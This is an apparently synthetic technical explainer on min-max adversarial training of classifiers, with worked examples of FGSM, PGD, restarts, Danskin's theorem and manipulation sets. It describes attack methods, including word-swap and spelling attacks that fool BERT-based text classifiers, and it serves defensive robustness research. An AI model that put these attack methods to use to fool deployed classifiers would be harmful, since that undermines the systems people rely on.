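# Min-max adversarial training of classifiers when the attacker's manipulations are not known in advance

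## Classifiers, attackers and the set of allowed manipulations

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier hard to fool. In ordinary training, a developer shows the classifier examples and corrects its mistakes. In adversarial training, the developer first searches around each example for the altered version that the classifier handles worst, then trains on that version. This is a min-max problem, in which the developer minimises a loss that an imagined attacker maximises. Researchers have used the method since the mid-2010s, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used defences. The developer must specify in advance which alterations the attacker may make, but real attackers do not disclose this.

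### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of the colour values of its pixels. In CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small photographs, the labels are ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The function has adjustable parameters θ, often millions. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the training examples, which serves as an estimate of the expected loss E[L(θ, x, y)] over all the inputs the classifier might receive.

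A classifier with a low average loss can still have a very high loss on rare inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda, which the image network GoogLeNet labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, choosing whichever direction raised the loss. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The change to each pixel matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, and people cannot see it.

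Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an ε of 0.007 shifts the sum by roughly a thousand times m. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. *T-VSS* (2026) describes newer vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, as also highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

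Text classifiers fail in a similar way. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". A BERT language model tuned to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones labelled it negative. Changing "film" to "films" turned the label positive, though the edit does not make the review more favourable.

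An adversarial example is an altered input that the rules allow the attacker to submit, that keeps its true label, and that the classifier gets wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly for any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, including one made from scratch.

### The manipulation set and its budget

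The manipulation set S(x) contains every input the attacker may submit in place of x. (Papers also call it a perturbation set, and treat it as part of the "threat model".) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix this set before training because a low loss on every member of S(x) protects against all attacks that stay inside the set, whatever method the attacker uses. It does not guarantee protection against inputs outside the set.

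The commonest sets are balls. The attacker adds a change δ to x, and a norm measures the size of δ, which may not exceed a budget ε. Take an image of only two pixels, and suppose the attacker brightens one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, with a budget of 0.5:

| Norm | Size of the change | Allowed at ε = 0.5? | Shape of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | 0.4 | yes | square |
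| ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 | yes, just | disc |
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | no | diamond |

The size of an attacker's budget is meaningful only once the defender has specified a norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness out of 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this budget. Each image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes all of them by the full 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

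Many changes that look harmless fall outside any ℓp ball of reasonable size. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most images, is a large change in any ℓp norm. The shift gives each pixel its neighbour's value, which differs sharply from its own wherever the picture has an edge.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built several attacks of this kind for photographs in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added more in a later version of the paper. In the later version's common formulation, a function A takes the image and hidden settings δ and returns the altered image, so that S(x) = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}. For pixel noise, A adds δ to x. For warping, δ is a field of small arrows, one per pixel, and each pixel takes its colour from the place its arrow points to. The snow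 attack uses δ to set how strongly each flake shows, and the fog attack adjusts the settings of a program that draws fog. Recolouring, which other researchers had tried earlier, changes the image's colour scale. The ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε limits the settings rather than the pixels, so a warp with ε = 2 is not comparable to a snowfall with ε = 2.

For text and software, the set is more like a list of permitted edits with conditions attached. Morris and colleagues sort the conditions for text into four groups: the edit should preserve meaning, preserve grammar, change few characters, or avoid arousing a reader's suspicion. The attacker's purpose determines which conditions apply. For malware, *REPLICANT* (2026) adopts conditions like those that *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the program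 must still do its harm and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive the detector's preprocessing. An attacker can keep the malware working by transplanting benign code into it and deleting nothing.

### Keeping the true label

A manipulation must not change the true label. If x is a picture of a 3 and its set of altered versions S(x) includes pictures of a 5, adversarial training teaches the classifier to label those pictures as 3s.

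Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced that case in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by changing 20 pixels of a handwritten digit. They describe the true label with an oracle O, in practice a group of people, which gives the correct label for any input or reports that the input has none. Ideally, a defender would require f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ an attacker could make. Nobody can write O as a formula, so researchers use closeness to x instead and assume that inputs close to x share its label.

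Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that fixes this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a measure, every input with the same label as x would be nearer to x than any input with a different label. A classifier could then store one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. It would never make an error, so adversarial training would be unnecessary.

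Any workable S(x) is therefore likely to exclude some harmless changes, include some that alter the correct label, or both. The same researchers examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered images within that limit, aiming to change the label people would give. The guarantee was sound, but it covered too large a set of changes, so the classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images made by an automated method and 12% of those the researchers made by hand.

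A budget of 8/255 on colour photographs is safer than the generous 0.4, but some manipulations within it still appear to change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which a standard set of attacks defeated their best network, and had three people and the language model GPT-4 label them. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label, and estimated that people would score only about 90% on the whole attacked test set. The sample is thin, since all three people belonged to the research team. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some support from a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, again within 8/255.

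The sets that are not balls need the same check. Kaufmann and colleagues paid raters to label photographs before and after eight of their attacks. The raters correctly labelled 95.4% of the clean photographs and an average of 91.2% of the attacked ones, but only 80.2% of those attacked with Glitch, which greys the photograph and shifts its colours in horizontal bars.

Researchers disagree most openly about which manipulations to allow in text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, and stated that it preserves meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether it did, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". In one review, the attack had replaced "riveting" with "baffling". After the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, the attack's success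 rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Even strict thresholds are an imperfect filter, since *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that similarity scores between words or sentences do not reliably exclude swaps that change the meaning. An attack's reported success rate therefore depends heavily on how strictly the researcher defined S(x).

The label also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes its label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. A change can also be easy to notice and still keep the label. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, people watching a pirated boxing match put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight.

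### Access and accuracy

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute how each input value affects the loss. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but can submit inputs and observe the labels, sometimes for a limited number of tries. Such an attacker can also craft an altered input on their own network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target classifier too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box transfer attacks. Researchers generally prefer the white-box test, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the parameters leak.

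Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate, since a more thorough attack might find failures that the stated one missed.

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every attack on a list. Suppose a classifier labels ten unaltered inputs correctly. Attack A fools it on inputs 1, 2 and 3, and attack B fools it on inputs 4, 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 70% under each attack. Only inputs 7 to 10 withstand both, so union accuracy is 40%. If B had succeeded on the same inputs as A, union accuracy would have been 70%. The two separate scores and their average are 70% in both cases, so they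 cannot be used to distinguish between them. The main score of Kaufmann and colleagues is an average of this sort, over eight attacks, so it can be high even when an attacker free to choose among the eight would succeed much more often than the average indicates.

### What the defender may not know

Sometimes the defender knows the type of manipulation but not the budget. For example, a developer might train against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 while the attacker uses 16/255. A wrong guess about the budget can also mislead an evaluation. When Kang and colleagues tested warping on a network trained against ℓ2 changes, the network seemed well defended against small warps, but larger ones showed that the protection had not carried over.

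In other cases the defender has a complete list of manipulation types but does not know which the attacker will use or whether the attacker will switch between inputs. Union accuracy is the natural measure here. Research on "multi-attack robustness" mostly studies this situation, usually with a list of ℓp balls. The attacks in the test may be the same ones used in training.

A defender who doesn't know even the type of manipulation has a harder problem, because there is then no S(x) to put into the min-max formula. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the designer of the defence did not know and that leaves the true label unchanged. To measure robustness against such attacks, Kaufmann and colleagues assume a population of attacks, each with its own manipulation set. They draw an attack from the population, use it to search its set for the worst input it can find, and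 average the classifier's accuracy over many draws. Developers may not train on any attack in the test population, but they can find out what those attacks are once the benchmark is public, so the attacks then count as unforeseen only because developers agree to follow this rule.

Attackers do change type outside the laboratory, and online advertising is a well-documented case. Early ad blockers relied on lists of web addresses and fragments of page code. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) recount in *AdVersarial* how publishers and advertising networks responded with small, continual changes to their code. The blocker uBlock then began to search Facebook posts for the caption "Sponsored", and Facebook scrambled the code that produces the caption. The page looked the same to users, so no limit on pixel changes would have described this change.

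Some developers of ad blockers have since turned to classifiers that examine the rendered page as an image. These classifiers run in the user's browser, so an advertiser can download and study them, which makes the advertiser a white-box attacker. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues tested seven ad detectors and fooled all of them with slightly altered adverts, logos or page content. Kang and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as evidence that advertisers already perturb pixels to defeat ad blockers. The researchers made the perturbed adverts themselves, and the publishers they observed were rewriting page code.

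## Writing the min-max problem and taking a training step

Once the developer has specified the manipulation set, adversarial training becomes an optimisation problem. Mądry and colleagues look for the parameters θ that minimise

ρ(θ) = E[ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ S } ]

As before, y is the true label of x and δ is the attacker's change. S is the set of allowed changes, so S(x) is the set of all x + δ with δ in S. The inner maximisation searches S for the δ that gives the highest loss L on a single example, with θ fixed. E is the average over examples (x, y) from a distribution D, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower that average. If the manipulation is a warp or a word swap, the developer writes x′ ∈ S(x) instead of x + δ.

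In this formula, the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, and chooses a separate δ for each example, as a white-box attacker could.

Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published work on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation later applied the principle to planning with uncertain data. The planner specifies the values the data might take, then picks the plan with the least bad worst case. In 2015 Ruitong Huang and colleagues, and separately Uri Shaham and colleagues, used versions of the formula for neural networks, but approximated the inner maximum with a single step. Mądry and colleagues searched for it more thoroughly. They also pointed out that most existing work fits the formula, since attacks are methods for solving the inner problem and adversarial training is a method for solving the outer one.

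### What a small value guarantees

When a classifier mislabels an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If ρ(θ) is 0.07, at most about 10% of inputs can have an allowed change that fools the classifier, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.07.

ρ depends only on inputs inside some S(x), so a developer who trained against small pixel changes can't infer anything from ρ about how the classifier handles a warped photograph.

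The guarantee also requires the true maximum, averaged over D. In practice, the developer has a finite sample and a search that may miss the worst δ. If the search misses it, the developer will underestimate ρ.

### An exact solution for a linear classifier

The inner maximum usually can't be computed exactly for a neural network, but it has a formula for a linear classifier. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two classes, falls as the margin rises, so the attacker maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

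Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's best move is the one from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, which shifts every input value by ε in the harmful direction. Shifting the i-th value lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so the worst margin is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1. The clean margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and ‖w‖₁ is 3. The attacker lowers the first value and raises the second:

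| Budget ε | Worst input | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The classifier withstands any budget below 0.5 on this example and fails above it.

With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead subtracts ε times the Euclidean length of w from the margin. That length is √5, or about 2.24, so at ε = 0.6 the worst margin is about 0.16 and the classifier still classifies the example correctly.

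Training a linear classifier requires no search for the worst manipulation, because the developer can put the formula for the worst margin directly into the loss. The loss then penalizes large weights, since each one adds to the amount the attacker can subtract from the margin.

### The training loop

For a neural network the developer has to search for δ again at every step. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL, gives the procedure in roughly this form:

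```
choose starting parameters θ
repeat:
    draw a batch B of training examples
    g ← 0
    for each (x, y) in B:
        δ* ← the allowed change with the highest loss found by a search
        g ← g + ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)
    θ ← θ − (α / |B|) · g
```

∇θ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, the direction in which a small change to θ raises the loss fastest. The learning rate α scales the step. Apart from the line that finds δ*, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

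In the linear example, with ε = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the search returns the worst input (0.4, 1.1). The gradient of the logistic loss there is about −0.57 × (0.4, 1.1), so the training step moves w from (2, −1) to about (2.11, −0.68). The worst margin rises from −0.3 to 0.09, so the classifier now withstands the attack. An ordinary step on the unaltered x with the same learning rate moves w to about (2.09, −0.95) and leaves the worst margin at −0.21. This step is shorter because the clean loss was already low, and it increases the first weight without reducing the magnitude of the second by much.

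The search takes a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps per search on CIFAR-10, so each example needed about eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training. Text is even harder because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) report in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that the most common approach for text is to attack an ordinarily trained model once and add the results to the training data. This avoids repeating the search during training, but the added examples are the worst ones for the old parameters and may be harmless to the new ones. Other developers keep the search and run it on the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words. These methods have had limited success, which researchers attribute to a mismatch between the altered numbers and any text an attacker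 could write.

### Danskin's theorem

The loop treats δ* as a constant when it computes the gradient, even though the worst δ depends on θ. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which this is correct.

Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S. Suppose that S is compact (closed and bounded, like an ℓp ball), and that L has a gradient in θ which varies continuously with both θ and δ. When θ moves in a direction h, φ then changes at the rate

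φ′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ attains the maximum at θ }

If a single δ* attains the maximum, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), the quantity in the training loop. The worst δ may shift as θ changes, but for a small step the shift has a negligible effect on the loss.

This holds in the linear example. Differentiating the worst margin w·x − 0.6‖w‖₁ with respect to the two weights gives (1 − 0.6, 0.5 + 0.6) = (0.4, 1.1). This is the worst input, which is also the gradient of the margin when the developer holds that input fixed.

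Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in two ways. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) generalizes the theorem to allow kinks, but still requires a δ that truly attains the maximum.

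More seriously, the search often fails to supply such a δ. A wrong δ can even give a gradient of zero, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out. For example, the hinge loss is zero for any margin above 1. In the linear example at ε = 0.4, the worst margin is 0.3 and the hinge loss there is 0.7. A search that returned x unchanged would find a margin of 1.5, so the loss and gradient would both be zero and the example would contribute nothing to the training step.

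Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still holds on a smaller set S′, in which the δ from the search is the worst. The training step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example the search found, but it can raise the loss at a worse point elsewhere in S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that with an inexact search the theorem "does not strictly apply", and relies on the method's record in practice. Mądry and colleagues' practical evidence is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. But they measured that loss with the same search they used for training, so it would also fall if the network had only become harder to search.

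### When several changes are equally bad

Even if the search finds an exact maximiser δ, a step against the gradient there may not lower φ, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues state, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small enough step always lowers φ if the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which several δ attain the maximum.

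When several values of δ maximise the loss, a gradient step computed at one of them can raise the worst loss. For example, let the loss be L = θ₁ + 3δθ₂ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst loss is θ₁ + 3|θ₂|. At θ = (0, 0) every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. Suppose the search returns δ = 1, where the gradient is (1, 3). A descent step of size η leads to θ = (−η, −3η). The loss at δ = 1 falls by 10η, but the attacker can switch to δ = −1, where the loss is now −η + 9η = 8η. The worst loss has risen by 8η, however small η is. Moving to θ = (−η, 0) instead would have lowered it by η.

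Mądry and colleagues make an error in their proof. They show that φ rises when θ moves along the gradient, and conclude that it falls when θ moves the opposite way. That is true of a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a sharp minimum, from which it rises in both directions.

Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties cause the same trouble. If the example starts at θ = (0, 0.01), δ = 1 is the only maximiser and Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. A very short step lowers the worst loss, but any η above 0.0075 overshoots the valley and raises it. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* presents evidence that image classifiers have many near-ties. Searches from different starting points ended at changes that were far apart but had similarly high losses.

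Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. The developer collects several worst inputs for the same example, computes the gradient at each, finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, and steps in the opposite direction. In the small case, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their shortest weighted average is (1, 0), so DDi finds the right direction. If all the searches had returned δ = 1, however, DDi would have made the same mistake as the ordinary loop.

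The experimental support for DDi is limited. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it raised robustness more stably, and faster early in training, for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales values within the network). Ordinary adversarial training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they write that "current theory is unable to explain this". In his lecture, Cevher says that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

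The small case suggests one reason. The bad step to (−η, −3η) raises the worst loss, and the worst change there is δ = −1, with gradient (1, −3). The next ordinary step leads to (−2η, 0) and lowers the worst loss by more than it rose, to −2η, the same value two ideal steps would have reached.

A general result supports this for losses that are convex in θ, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the problem in which the attacker may move an input any distance but pays a penalty proportional to the squared distance. It bounds how much the worst-case loss, evaluated at the average of the parameters over H training steps, exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss. The bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√H and another equal to the average amount by which the searches missed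 the true maximum. Ties add nothing to the second term, and longer training does not remove it. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the result only suggests that a weak search is a bigger problem than a tie.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also note that a high enough penalty guarantees a single worst input, so Danskin's theorem applies. With such a penalty, the worst input is so close to the original that training resembles ordinary training.

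The closest work to a reply to DDi is by Raina and colleagues, again with Cevher as a co-author, who tested it on text. They trained a language model to classify film reviews and attacked it with small spelling changes. Under attack, the ordinarily trained model was 20.1% accurate and the DDi model 66.7%. But the DDi model put almost 100% confidence in nearly every answer, which removed the small changes in confidence that guide the attack's search. When the researchers rescaled the confidences to normal levels, searched again, and tried the resulting reviews on the original DDi model, its accuracy was 22.9%. They traced the overconfidence to a detail of DDi that sets every gradient to the same length. Adding this detail to ordinary training produced a similar false gain, from 20.1% to 59.1%. These experiments don't weaken the mathematical objection, but they undermine DDi as a remedy for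 text and raise the question of how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from better directions.

### Different losses for attacker and defender

Some of the same researchers later traced the trouble to the min-max formula itself. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues object that the formula gives both players the same loss. The developer cares whether the label is right. Cross-entropy is a sensible substitute for the developer because a low enough value rules out an error, but a high value does not imply one.

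Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes, the first of which is correct. One manipulation makes the classifier output probabilities of (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), a wrong answer with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Another makes it output (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), a correct answer with a cross-entropy of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the second and so fails to cause an error. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the gap between the score of some wrong label and the score of the true one, while the developer still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting input.

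The main benefit they report is stability. In standard adversarial training, robust accuracy often peaks and then declines. In the CIFAR-10 results that Cevher reproduces, it fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with the new attacker. A developer who stopped standard training at its peak would have gained nothing by switching. The guarantee from a small ρ also holds despite the objection, since a true maximum near zero leaves no room for errors.

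### Network capacity

A training method that solves the min-max problem perfectly may still produce a poor classifier, because the smallest possible ρ may be large. Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects this minimum by starting with a very small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and repeatedly doubling its size. The attacker could change pixel brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small networks learned to classify the digits well from unaltered images, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave every image the same label.

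This collapse gives a lower ρ when the network is too small to resist the attack. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, which no attacker can raise. If a network classifies clean digits well but an attacker can make it give the true label a probability of 0.01, its worst loss is about 4.6.

Larger networks avoid the collapse because they can represent more complicated boundaries between classes. A robust classifier has to separate the whole balls around the training points, and a simple boundary that separates the points themselves may cut through those balls. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, ρ fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% under adversarial training and from 92.7% to 95.2% under ordinary training.

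The size of S matters for the same reason. Adding manipulations to S can raise the inner maximum for any given θ but cannot lower it, so the smallest achievable ρ cannot fall. A developer who widens S to cover attacks they cannot predict may need a larger network to avoid the collapse.

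## Searching for the worst input with gradient steps and restarts

The developer still has to fill in one line of the training loop, which searches for δ*, the allowed change with the highest loss. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that an exact search is NP-hard for a neural network, so developers use an approximate one. They follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as computing the gradient for the parameters.

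### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on the panda photograph took a single step. Researchers call it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so nearly every pixel moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) confirms that this step gives the exact worst case for linear and logistic regression under an ℓ∞ budget, as in the earlier linear example.

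A neural network's loss is curved, and the gradient at x gives only the slope at x. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM gets nearly the same result as a longer search. For large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples did badly on clean images and had no robustness to attacks that searched longer. FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network can learn to recognise them. Since the attacker uses the true label to compute the change, the change reveals the label, which is called label leaking.

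### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The name comes from minimisation, and here the method descends on the negative of the loss, which means that it climbs. For an ℓ∞ budget, the search is:

```
δ ← a random point of the set
repeat K times:
    g ← ∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    δ ← the point of the set nearest to δ
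return δ
```

The first line is the random start, which draws each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε. The gradient line computes the slope at the current altered image, whereas FGSM computes it only at the original. The next line takes a signed step of size α. The last line of the loop is the projection, which for an ℓ∞ ball clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step of 2, a change of 7 that grows to 9 is clipped to 8. Implementations also clip the image to valid pixel values.

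### An example in which restarts matter

Suppose the attacker controls one number δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

L(δ) = max(0.6 − |δ − 0.5|, 1 − 2|δ + 0.8|, 0)

The loss has a broad peak of height 0.6 at δ = 0.5 and a steeper peak of height 1 at δ = −0.8. The classifier makes an error when the loss exceeds 0.8, which happens only when δ is between −0.9 and −0.7.

The loss rises to the right of δ = 0, so FGSM starting there jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the start. PGD starting at δ = 0 with steps of 0.1 climbs to δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.6. But it also misses the error, and extra steps only move it back and forth around the same peak.

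A random start to the left of −0.3 leads to the higher peak. That stretch is 0.7 long out of a total of 2, so one uniform random start finds the error with probability 0.35. A start between −0.3 and −0.1 doesn't move, because the loss is flat there. If the attacker searches from five random starts and keeps the result with the highest loss, the probability of finding the error is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 0.88. Picking a random point without climbing would find the error with probability only 0.1.

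The step size matters too. From δ = −0.45, steps of 0.1 reach the error at −0.75. Steps of 0.5 jump over it to −0.95, then back to −0.45, and so on forever.

### Step size, number of steps and loss

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 for MNIST with ε = 0.3, and seven steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 (on the 255-level scale). In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the search can reach the surface of the ball from its centre. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking, in which the search misses nearby errors because the network's gradients are misleading. More than ten steps brought no significant improvement.

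Fewer steps can be enough if they are larger. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and another with two steps of size 8, both from random starts. The two-step search was the weaker attack, but training with it lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack by only one percentage point, from 47.2% to 46.2%.

The developer can also let the step vary. Auto-PGD, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes, starts with large steps and later refines the search around the best point so far. It also adds momentum, so each move continues part of the previous one. In *A²*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) train a small attacker model that picks the type and size of each step for each example. Against four robust CIFAR-10 networks, ten steps of this attacker lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than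 ten ordinary PGD steps. Increasing PGD from ten steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only a further 0.7 to 1.5 points, so there was little room for improvement.

The search usually uses cross-entropy as its loss. The main alternative is the margin loss, a wrong class's score minus the true class's score, which Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise. It is common in evaluation, but Gowal and colleagues found that training with it can make a network less robust than training with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, their network trained with the margin loss was 54.7% accurate against a 40-step attack and 48.8% accurate against a stronger set of attacks, compared with 53.9% and 50.8% for the network trained with cross-entropy. The margin loss improved accuracy only against the weaker attack, so the network had partly learned to resist one kind of search.

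Gowal and colleagues also tried searching a slightly larger ball in training than in testing. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.8% to 51.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### Steps for other norms

The signed step suits the ℓ∞ ball because, of all moves that change no pixel by more than α, it raises the loss fastest. For other norms the fastest move is different. Take two pixels with gradient (3, −4):

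| Norm that limits the step | Fastest step of size α | Rise in loss, if the slope holds |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (α, −α) | 7α |
| ℓ2 | (0.6α, −0.8α) | 5α |
| ℓ1 | (0, −α) | 4α |

The ℓ2 step follows the gradient, scaled to length α. The ℓ1 step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, because the ℓ1 norm counts a unit of change equally in every value. A signed step of the same ℓ1 size would spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the loss would rise in proportion to the average size of the gradient's entries instead of the size of the largest.

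A pure ℓ1 step changes one value at a time, so changing a whole region takes many steps. Developers often divide the step among the values with the largest gradients instead. The projection also depends on the ball. If δ leaves an ℓ2 ball, the developer scales it down to length ε. If it leaves an ℓ1 ball, the developer moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, which leaves many pixels unchanged. A developer who trains against several balls at once needs a suitable step for each.

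### The landscape study

In the small example, a single search often ends at the wrong peak. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters for real networks, both ordinarily and adversarially trained. For each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball until the loss stopped rising.

The searches ended at many different maxima. Two maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their directions from the original image were nearly perpendicular. Along the line between them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Yet the final losses for each image were closely clustered, without outliers. The final losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

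From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any first-order attack, one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. In support, they note that most practical optimisation in machine learning is first-order. They compare robustness to these attacks with security in cryptography, where a system need only withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

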